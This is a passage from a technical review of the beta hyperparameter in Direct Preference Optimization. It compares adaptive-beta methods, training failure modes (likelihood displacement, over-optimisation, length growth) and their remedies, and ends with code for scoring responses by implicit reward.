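Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from the observation that people differ in how decisively they prefer one response to another. Economists represent such differences with mixed logit models, in which sensitivity to quality varies randomly across choices. MixDPO applies this idea to beta. It does not give each pair its own value but averages the predicted preference over a distribution of betas:

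L = −log E[σ(β × log-ratio margin)]

Here E is an average over beta. Training adjusts the distribution's shape along with the policy, starting from a mean of about 0.1. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, which they approximated with 16 random samples per update, and a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. The two versions took 1.02 and 1.1 times as long to train as DPO, respectively.

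Suppose beta is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and we average the preference probability over both values. If the policy strongly disagrees with a label, with a log-ratio margin of −40 nats, the pair's gradient weight is 0.046, compared with 0.098 for a fixed beta of 0.1. At +40 nats, the weight is 0.0030 instead of 0.0018. Averaging therefore reduces the influence of pairs that contradict what the policy has learned, some of which may be mislabelled or reflect minority views.

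The clearest gains came on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from more than 1,500 people chosen for their diversity. With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate against the SFT model was 51.1% for DPO, 59.6% for the log-normal version and 62.3% for the gamma version. On HH-RLHF, where DPO's win rate was 69.3%, the log-normal version was about 2 points better but the gamma version reached only 58.2%, so a poor choice of distribution can make the method much worse than DPO.

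The PRISM result is also less secure than the headline gain of 11.2 points suggests. In the paper's appendix, DPO has a win rate of 58.7% for the same model and dataset, and the gamma version has 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. With 425 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A log-normal distribution with fixed parameters scored 63.5% in the appendix, higher than the 61.0% for the learned version in the main results. Most of the benefit may therefore come from averaging over several betas rather than from learning the right distribution.

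Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. This variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF, which relied on about 115 annotators, and stayed higher on the two more diverse datasets. That pattern is plausible, but the learned scale of beta is harder to interpret, because doubling beta and halving every log-ratio margin leaves the loss unchanged.

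### Mutual information: a margin for each pair

In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build on SimPO, the reference-free loss described earlier. Their method, RMiPO, keeps beta fixed but sets SimPO's margin γ separately for each pair.

The adjustment uses pointwise mutual information, the log of a response's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without it. A generic reply such as "That's a great question" is likely with or without the prompt, so it scores low. Writing D for the chosen response's mutual information minus the rejected one's, the margin is:

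γ = 0.3 + 1.3 × exp(−max(0, D))

If D is 0 or negative, γ is 1.6. It falls to 0.78 when D is 1 and to 0.36 when D is 3, so the requirement is lower for pairs that the policy already distinguishes by their relevance to the prompt.

On AlpacaEval 2, RMiPO had length-adjusted win rates of 38.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 32.1% and 44.7% for SimPO. SimPER, which has no beta or margin to tune, scored 37.8% and 48.5%, so much of this gain may not require adaptation.

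Liao and colleagues keep beta fixed, arguing that it only rescales the gradient and does not change where training converges. Their formula contradicts this, because beta also multiplies the log-probability gap inside the logistic function. They acknowledge elsewhere that the method needs a reasonable beta, which they set to 2.0. Their results support an adaptive margin but provide little evidence about an adaptive beta.

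### The fixed-beta baselines and the new settings

An adaptive method should have to beat the best fixed beta, with the learning rate tuned for that beta and a similar number of trial runs for both methods. The five studies meet this standard to different degrees.

| Method | Fixed betas in the DPO baseline | New settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-DPO | 0.1 by default | Response strength α, averaging rate, share of pairs kept |
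| Epsilon-DPO | 0.01, the best value from an earlier search | Size of the test change ε |
| SP²DPO | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | Lower and upper limits, annotators, prompts |
| MixDPO | 0.1 | Type of distribution, starting shape, a second learning rate |
| RMiPO | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | Lowest and highest γ |

Beta-DPO has the clearest baseline problem. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues report length-adjusted win rates of 21.0% for DPO and 23.6% for beta-DPO. Lee and colleagues give a DPO result of 26.8% for the same model, taken from the SimPO paper, which is higher than both. The DPO baseline for summarisation is also doubtful. DPO's win rate fell to 25% at a sampling temperature of 1, while beta-DPO's was 54%. Wu and colleagues' default beta was 0.1, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 on the same preferences and found DPO fairly robust to temperature.

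The evidence for epsilon-DPO is stronger, because its main DPO baseline used a beta of 0.01. Lee and colleagues also compared the two methods on HH-RLHF at four starting betas from 0.01 to 0.5, and epsilon-DPO's best result beat DPO's best. But they used one learning rate throughout that test. On UltraFeedback, they searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε for their own method and copied the DPO scores from another paper.

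A lower fixed beta might also explain part of the gain. Liao and colleagues list 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the search range for DPO, so the best value, 0.01, was the lowest in the range. Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat models did best at still lower values, though with different starting models and data. Epsilon-DPO can reach such values during training, but the baseline could not. Training DPO with beta fixed at 0.003 and 0.005 would show how much of the improvement comes from adjusting beta for individual pairs.

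The new settings also need tuning. Beta-DPO's default filter removes 20% of each batch, but Wu and colleagues found that removing 30% worked best for Pythia-2.8B and 50% for Pythia-410M. Epsilon-DPO is simpler, and an ε of 0.01 worked best for both of its main models. RMiPO's margin limits of 0.3 and 1.6 match the ends of the range that Liao and colleagues list for tuning SimPO, so the method benefits from earlier searches that its developers did not repeat.

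### Results from other groups

Other researchers have often reused the published scores instead of rerunning the experiments. Lee and colleagues took beta-DPO's result from its original paper. Liao and colleagues probably also copied their scores for beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO on the two Instruct models, since these match the original papers' scores to the last reported digit.

Liao and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent test, with further results for two models that start from supervised fine-tuning on conversations. They report tuning each method within its recommended range. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

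| Starting model | DPO | Beta-DPO | Epsilon-DPO | RMiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 15.1% | 15.7% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 18.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 25.2% |

Epsilon-DPO again scored 7 to 8 points higher than DPO, while beta-DPO's advantage was large for Llama and negligible for Mistral. If the DPO scores also came from an earlier paper, as they seem to for the Instruct models, small differences in set-up could explain some of the gap.

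The differences were much smaller on tests that do not depend on a judge's preferences. On average across six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, epsilon-DPO scored 0.5 points higher than DPO for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.1 points higher for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Beta-DPO scored 0.7 and 0.3 points higher than DPO for the same two models, respectively.

Epsilon-DPO is therefore the method of changing beta most worth trying, especially on chat data. Tuning a fixed beta and the learning rate should come first, since none of these studies shows that adapting beta can replace that tuning.

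### Whether a per-pair beta still fits one KL-penalised objective

The DPO derivation allows beta to vary by prompt, but not between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The RLHF objective can apply a different KL coefficient to each prompt, and the term containing Z(x) still cancels because both responses in a pair share the same beta.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose beta is 0.1 for the closely matched pairs, A with B and B with C, and 0.3 for the widely separated pair, A with C. The target log-ratio margins are then 10 nats for B over A, 10 for C over B, and 6.7 for C over A. But the first two margins add up to 20 nats for C over A, so no policy can meet all three targets. Training would produce a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

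This contradiction does not arise in many datasets, because they contain only one pair per prompt. With such datasets, SP²DPO has a fixed objective, and the KL coefficient for each prompt depends on the language models' ratings. Beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO are harder to interpret even then, because their betas depend on the current policy. Their objective therefore changes during training, and the final policy is not the solution for any beta the developer chose.

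MixDPO is compatible with a single KL coefficient if the randomness describes how decisively people choose, because then only the noise in the labels varies. RMiPO cannot be interpreted this way because it has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps beta fixed as the KL coefficient and puts information about the strength of each preference into a separate margin term with its own coefficient. Pairs can then have different targets while beta keeps the same meaning for all of them.

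## How DPO training goes wrong and what beta can fix

DPO loss can fall steadily while the model's responses get worse. Most warning signs appear in metrics that training software already logs or that a developer can compute from saved checkpoints. Raising beta helps with several kinds of failure because it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. But a higher beta can't make up for pairs whose responses are too alike, or for good responses that are missing from the data.

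### The chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. The table compares two policies on one preference pair, with beta at 0.1.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio | +2 | −3 |
| Rejected log-ratio | −5 | −10 |
| Log-ratio margin | 7 | 7 |
| Loss | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model | 7.4 times | 1/20 |

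Under the second policy, both responses have become much less likely, so other responses must have gained the probability these two lost. In the training log, the reward for chosen responses is negative and falling, while the reward margin looks healthy.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It seems odd at first, because the gradient of the loss explicitly pushes the chosen response up. But the two responses share the model's parameters, so pushing the rejected response down can pull the chosen one down too. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the log-probabilities in proportion to:

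chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

Suppose the model has a single parameter, and the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are g_c = 1 and g_r = 2. A DPO update moves the parameter in the direction g_c − g_r = −1, so a step of size 1 lowers the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 2, and the margin still grows by 1. In general, the chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖², which is more likely when the two responses are similar.

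Beta multiplies both changes by the same positive number, so it can't turn the fall into a rise, but it does affect the size of the fall. In the one-parameter example, the chosen response's log-probability falls by one nat for every nat of margin. Reaching the target margin for a 75% preference would lower it by 11 nats with beta at 0.1 and by 2.2 nats with beta at 0.5.

The probability that the preferred response loses can go to responses with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

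| Model | Preference | Preferred answer's probability | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

Only the last case is harmless. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the vectors that the model's output layer uses to score tokens. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" favours tokens whose vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction can cancel much of the negative meaning that the two words share, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

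They then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better than answers. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

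A falling chosen reward can be harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average chosen log-ratio is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the paper's summarisation experiments, win rates first improved as this average fell and got worse only beyond a certain point. Razin and colleagues also think that likelihood displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning. To tell whether a fall is harmful, a developer has to sample responses and see what has become more likely.

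#### Filtering pairs and adding a likelihood term

Razin and colleagues' preferred remedy is to remove pairs whose responses the model represents too similarly. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c and H_r are sums of the model's internal vectors over the positions in each response. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability, and the formula has the same structure as the gradient condition above. In experiments on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. The number of edits separating the two responses had no such relationship with the change in probability.

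In the refusal experiment, training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. Filtering therefore means discarding at least 85% of the dataset, which suggests that collecting more distinct pairs is better. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models.

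The other common remedy is the imitation term that Llama 3 used, which adds the chosen response's negative log-likelihood to the loss, weighted by a coefficient α. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that SLiC-HF, which dates from 2023 like DPO, already combined a ranking loss with a likelihood term. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the imitation term prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did.

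Beta affects the balance between the two terms of this loss. With beta at 0.1, the DPO term starts with a gradient weight of 0.05. An α of 0.2 on the summed log-probability gives the likelihood term four times that weight, but if the software averages over 200 tokens, the likelihood term's weight is only 0.001, a fiftieth of DPO's. Lowering beta to 0.01 cuts DPO's initial weight to 0.005 and leaves the likelihood term unchanged. AdamW cancels this change when DPO is the only term, but not here, because beta scales only one of the two terms. A developer who changes beta may therefore need to retune α.

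### Labels that never disagree

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that beta loses control of the final policy when one response always wins. The target log-ratio margin grows without limit as the preference approaches certainty:

| Preference probability | Target margin, beta 0.1 | Target margin, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
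| 75% | 11 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 99.99% | 92 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

When people always prefer one response to another, the loss −log σ(β × margin) keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of beta. For example, if the reference model gives each response a 50% probability, DPO's optimum gives the preferred one 100% and the other 0%, even with beta at 1,000.

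Recorded labels are often unanimous even though people rarely are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Usually only one annotator labels each comparison, so the record can't show any disagreement.

RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry model, which would also imply infinite rewards here. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits such labels and outputs finite rewards. The KL penalty can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

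#### The IPO loss

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. With Δ for the log-ratio margin, the resulting loss on a pair is:

L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

IPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 5 nats when beta is 0.1 and 50 nats when beta is 0.01. For a pair with a margin of 7 nats and a beta of 0.1, DPO would keep widening the margin, whereas IPO would narrow it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared term in IPO's loss discourages large departures from the reference model's log-probability gap.

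In the example with two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the better one a probability of σ(1/(2β)):

| Beta | DPO optimum | IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 5 | 100% | 52% |

Implementations scale the target differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses (βΔ − 1)², whose target is 1/β, so a beta of 0.1 there gives a target of 10 nats instead of 5.

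Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with a few possible responses and no language model. When they compared each pair of three responses once and the results formed a consistent ranking, DPO converged on the top response at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when beta was high.

Another of their examples is harder to explain. With four responses and beta at 0.1, DPO chose one that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO chose a response that beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time. If every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total share of wins, so it ranks IPO's choice above DPO's. DPO's choice must therefore come from something else in the experiment, such as how pairs were sampled or when training stopped.

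#### How much this matters in a real run

The argument applies to training that never stops. Once a pair's reward margin is large, its gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Under plain gradient descent, each doubling of the number of steps then adds only about (log 2)/β to the log-ratio margin, or 7 nats when beta is 0.1 and 1.4 nats when it is 0.5. Beta therefore still matters in a finite run, which is why the sweeps described earlier found that higher values usually kept the policy closer to the reference model. Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a defence.

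IPO also fails to prevent some of the damage. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* reports that models trained on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO lost significant accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, which have little to do with the preference data. A method with a separate KL term kept its performance. IPO sets a finite target for the margin on training pairs, which does not directly constrain what the policy does on other prompts.

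Label smoothing is a smaller change to DPO that also gives a finite target. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε. The version that Kruzhilov lists as cDPO has this loss:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) equals 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, the target margin is log 9 divided by beta, or about 22 nats at a beta of 0.1. Doubling beta halves this margin, so beta again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. The developer has to choose ε, and the same value applies to clear and doubtful labels.

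*LatentCP-DPO*, a 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, estimates the uncertainty from data instead. It trains a pilot DPO model, uses held-out labels to find a range of plausible reward gaps for each pair, and then trains the final policy against the worst case in that range, which reduces the margins on uncertain pairs. On Qwen3-8B, the method made the sets of plausible rankings 2.8% smaller than DPO's at the same requested coverage, with nearly the same pairwise accuracy (66.6% against 66.5%). Liu and colleagues also prove that training against the worst case can introduce a bias that adding unlabelled examples does not remove.

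### Quality falls as the KL divergence grows

Over-optimisation was a known problem of RLHF before DPO existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised against one of these imperfect copies, they could measure what happened to the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they described it with this curve:

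R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. When both are positive, the score rises with d until d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that win rates showed the same rise and then decline as beta fell and the KL divergence grew. In its experiments, Pythia models trained for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the data don't show that their formula is the best one.

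Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the exact location of each peak is uncertain. The overall pattern is better supported, because it appeared with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and again when the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH-RLHF using DPO and SLiC.

Model size mattered as much as beta. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. A beta that works on a small test model may therefore be higher than a larger model needs.

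The researchers also suggest why a small beta is riskier. In theory, training depends on β log Z(x), which acts as an estimate of a prompt's value. In the earlier three-response example, this estimate is 0.70 when beta is very large, which is the reference model's average reward. It rises to 1.03 when beta is 1 and 1.84 when beta is 0.1, and it approaches 2, the highest reward of any response, as beta nears zero. A small beta makes the estimate depend on the response with the highest reward, and if the data do not include that response, the reward assigned to it may be wrong.

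Raising beta or stopping earlier moves a run back towards the peak win rate. Saving a checkpoint every quarter of an epoch and measuring each one's win rate and KL divergence takes less compute than repeating the whole run at a new beta.

### When the data miss the good responses

A higher beta can slow the shift of probability towards unseen responses but does not reliably prevent it. In a toy experiment from the same study, a small recurrent network learned from one preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, with similar trends at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs spread that probability differently, because many policies fit a single comparison equally well.

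*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty itself is too weak for this problem. Suppose a policy gives one response a probability of 50% and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. The table compares the KL divergence with the ratio of policy probability to reference probability, averaged over responses sampled from the policy.

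| Response's reference probability | Expected appearances in 10,000 samples | KL divergence | Average probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 nats | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 6.2 nats | 250,000 |

In the second row, the data almost certainly contain nothing about the response, yet the KL divergence is only about twice as high. The average ratio, which equals the chi-squared divergence up to a constant, is a thousand times higher. Huang and colleagues prove that this divergence measures how well a reward learned from the reference model's samples transfers to the new policy.

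Their method, χPO, penalises both divergences. In the DPO loss, this changes one function. Where DPO takes log z of the probability ratio z, χPO uses:

φ(z) = z + log z

χPO greatly reduces how much the policy can favour a response. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about exp(R/β). With χPO, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For a range of 2 and a beta of 0.1, those limits are about 485 million and 21.

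χPO also separates the two policies from the start of this section. With beta at 0.1, its loss is 0.21 for log-ratios of +2 and −5, and 0.40 for −3 and −10. DPO gives both a loss of 0.403. The extra z rewards a policy for raising the chosen response, though for whole responses z can become enormous. A log-ratio of 10 nats is a ratio of 22,000, so the method clips large reward margins, and a beta tuned for DPO will not carry over.

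Huang and colleagues' main guarantee is that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference data cover well. The number of pairs it needs grows with the average ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference model's, so it doesn't need the broader coverage that DPO does. They also construct a case in which DPO either over-optimises or stays far too close to the reference model, whatever the value of beta.

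The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a policy class that contains the optimum. It weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for general preferences. The theory shows what a KL penalty lacks, but it can't be used to choose beta in practice because the best beta for χPO depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

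They also show that a likelihood term does not solve the coverage problem in general. Earlier proofs to the contrary assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Language models do not satisfy this assumption. The term can still be worth adding to counter displacement, as the refusal experiment showed.

### One beta for prompts that need different amounts of change

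A reference model may already answer some prompts well and others badly. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a large family of losses including DPO and IPO can't improve the bad answers without making the good ones worse. Their ideal policy gives responses probabilities in proportion to human preferences.

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 75% of the time and the reference model already produces it 75% of the time. If the goal is to match people's preference rate, training should change nothing. But the log-ratio margin starts at 0, and fitting the labels requires a margin of log 3 divided by beta. DPO therefore raises the first response's probability to 90% with beta at 1, and to more than 99.999% with beta at 0.1. Only an infinite beta would leave the policy unchanged, and it would also prevent any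 improvement elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues also object to how DPO behaves between the extremes of beta. They want a very high beta to give the reference model and a very low one to give the ideal policy, but in DPO a very low beta gives a policy that always produces the single most preferred response. Their method, EXPO, replaces the implicit reward with a preference term and an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. They report that EXPO avoided such degenerate solutions in a controlled test and beat DPO-based methods in win rate on real preference data.

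The criticism also applies to RLHF with a perfect, separate reward model, which has the same optimal policy and so would also move from 75% to more than 99.999%. The paper's subtitle, *No Need for an Implicit Reward Model*, makes the problem sound more specific to the implicit reward than it is. The shift is reasonable if the goal is to satisfy as many people as possible, because always giving the response that 75% of people prefer satisfies more of them than giving it 75% of the time. It is a poor result if the model should produce varied writing or represent a range of opinions.

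For DPO, the theorem means that raising beta protects good behaviour but also slows improvement. The theorem applies when beta is the same for all prompts, so varying beta by prompt could in principle avoid this tradeoff, if there is a reliable way to identify the prompts on which the model's behaviour needs to change.

### Responses keep getting longer

Park and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO kept making responses longer during training, even after win rates stopped improving. They attributed the added length to annotators' preference for longer answers, which DPO amplifies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which Park co-wrote, investigated beta's role by fitting a straight line to the log-ratios of sampled responses against their length.

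Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in runs with a tighter KL constraint. The researchers suggest that a model learns the simplest feature first when it has little capacity or can't change much. This is consistent with the earlier finding that lower betas produced longer responses in Mistral 7B. With a lower beta, the policy changes more in total, so its responses can become much longer even if length accounts for a smaller share of the change because the policy also learns other features.

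Raising beta is therefore only a partial remedy. A more direct one subtracts a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this cost adds a term to the reward margin:

reward margin = β · (log-ratio margin) + α · (|y_c| − |y_r|)

If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the pair starts with a reward margin of 1 instead of 0. Length alone then explains part of the label, so the initial loss is 0.31 instead of 0.69 and the gradient weight is about half as large.

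The same study tested Park and colleagues' length correction on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but the model still over-optimised, possibly more than before. At low KL divergence, the corrected version did worse than standard DPO. Verbosity is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exploit. Another option for reducing length bias is length-normalised DPO, which has its own scale for beta. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses addresses the bias in the preference data, where it originates.

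### Reward accuracy looks good but the policy ranks badly

Training software usually logs how often the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. A developer can also check how often the policy gives it the higher probability. In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues measured both on held-out UltraFeedback pairs:

| Beta | Mistral 7B, implicit reward | Mistral 7B, probability | Tülu 2 7B, implicit reward | Tülu 2 7B, probability |
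|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At the usual beta of 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but ranking them by the model's probabilities was slightly less accurate than chance. The paper's text says that the accuracy of ranking by probability correlates positively with the strength of the constraint, but its figures show accuracy rising as beta falls, weakening the constraint.

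The gap arises because DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats. A margin of 11 nats makes the implicit reward rank the pair correctly, but the policy still favours the rejected response by 9 nats. With beta at 0.1, that margin already meets the target for a 75% preference. With beta at 0.01, the target is 110 nats, which the policy can reach only by reversing the order. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that also found DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking.

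Ranking by probability is an imperfect test, however. Long responses have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so a good detailed answer can rank below a poor short one. A model can also score high and still write poor responses, as the degenerate Tülu 2 model did, so lowering beta just to raise the score would be a mistake.

The implicit reward's accuracy is no better for choosing between runs. In the over-optimisation study, it had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The DPO loss was also a poor guide to win rate. Accuracy and loss are both computed on responses the model didn't write, and a model can rank those correctly while writing bad responses itself.

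### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| Symptom | Check | Effect of a higher beta | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses lose probability | Plot chosen and rejected log-ratios separately; read samples for reversed meanings | Limits the fall but does not reverse it | Use more distinct pairs; add a likelihood term |
| Margins keep growing on near-certain labels | Divide the reward margin by beta and see whether it levels off | Slows the growth but sets no limit | Label smoothing, IPO or fewer steps |
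| Quality falls as KL grows | Measure win rate and KL at each quarter of an epoch | Usually helps | Stop earlier; collect responses from the current policy |
| Responses get longer | Track average length and length-adjusted win rate | Helps only partly | Balance lengths in the data; add a length correction |
| Reward accuracy is high but ranking by probability is poor | Compare both accuracies with those of the reference model | Tends to widen the gap | Judge sampled responses; improve the SFT model first |

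## Using the implicit reward to score responses

After a DPO run, developers can use the policy and its reference model to score any response to a prompt, including responses that neither model generated. They have used these scores to label new preference pairs, select training data and reward individual steps of a solution. The scores take little compute, but they are often less accurate than those of an explicit reward model, which outputs a score directly.

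### Computing a score

Scoring does not involve generating text. Each model reads the prompt and response in a single forward pass, which gives a probability for every token of the response. The score is the difference between the two summed log-probabilities:

```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def token_logps(model, prompt, response):
    # prompt, response: one-dimensional tensors of token ids
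    ids = torch.cat([prompt, response])
    logits = model(ids[None]).logits[0, :-1]
    logps = logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
    picked = logps.gather(-1, ids[1:, None])[:, 0]
    return picked[len(prompt) - 1:]      # response tokens only

def log_ratio(policy, ref, prompt, response):
    return (token_logps(policy, prompt, response)
            - token_logps(ref, prompt, response)).sum()
```

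Scoring must use the same reference model and prompt format as the DPO run. If training included the token that ends a response, scoring should include it too, because DPO can change that token's probability a lot.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses:

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −142 | −150 | +8 | 0.8 |
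| B | −95 | −97 | +2 | 0.2 |
| C | −88 | −83 | −5 | −0.5 |

The implicit reward ranks A first and C last, although C is the most likely response under the policy. Multiplying the log-ratios by any positive beta leaves this order unchanged, so *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, omits beta from its scoring formula. These scores can only be compared between responses to the same prompt, because the implicit reward leaves out a constant that differs between prompts.

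The beta used in training still matters because it influenced the log-ratios. Models trained with betas of 0.01 and 0.1 can rank the same responses differently, and rescaling their scores will not remove the difference. Beta also affects any preference probabilities calculated from the scores.

For a model trained with length-normalised DPO, the score should be the average log-ratio per token rather than the sum. Suppose one response has a total log-ratio of 6 over 300 tokens and another has 5 over 100 tokens. The first response has the larger sum, but its average is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the second.

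### Credit for individual tokens

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so each token has its own implicit reward:

r̂ₜ = β · [log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice and gives these terms no separate meaning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, derived DPO again with each token as a separate choice. Write V for the value of a partial text, meaning the best KL-penalised reward that the policy can expect from there on. For the optimal policy:

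r̂ₜ = (reward for token t) + V(text after token t) − V(text before token t)

A token can therefore earn credit by raising the value of the partial response, even if the reward arrives only at the end. When we add up the terms, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the β log Z(x) term in the original derivation.

The earlier two-token example, in which A leads to a reward of 2 or 0 and B always leads to 1, shows how this works. With beta at 1, the optimal policy has these implicit rewards:

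| Response | First token | Ending | Total | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2 |
| A, bad ending | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 | 0 |
| B | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 1 |

Each total is the true reward minus 1.24. Token A gets positive credit before any reward arrives, because it makes the good ending possible.
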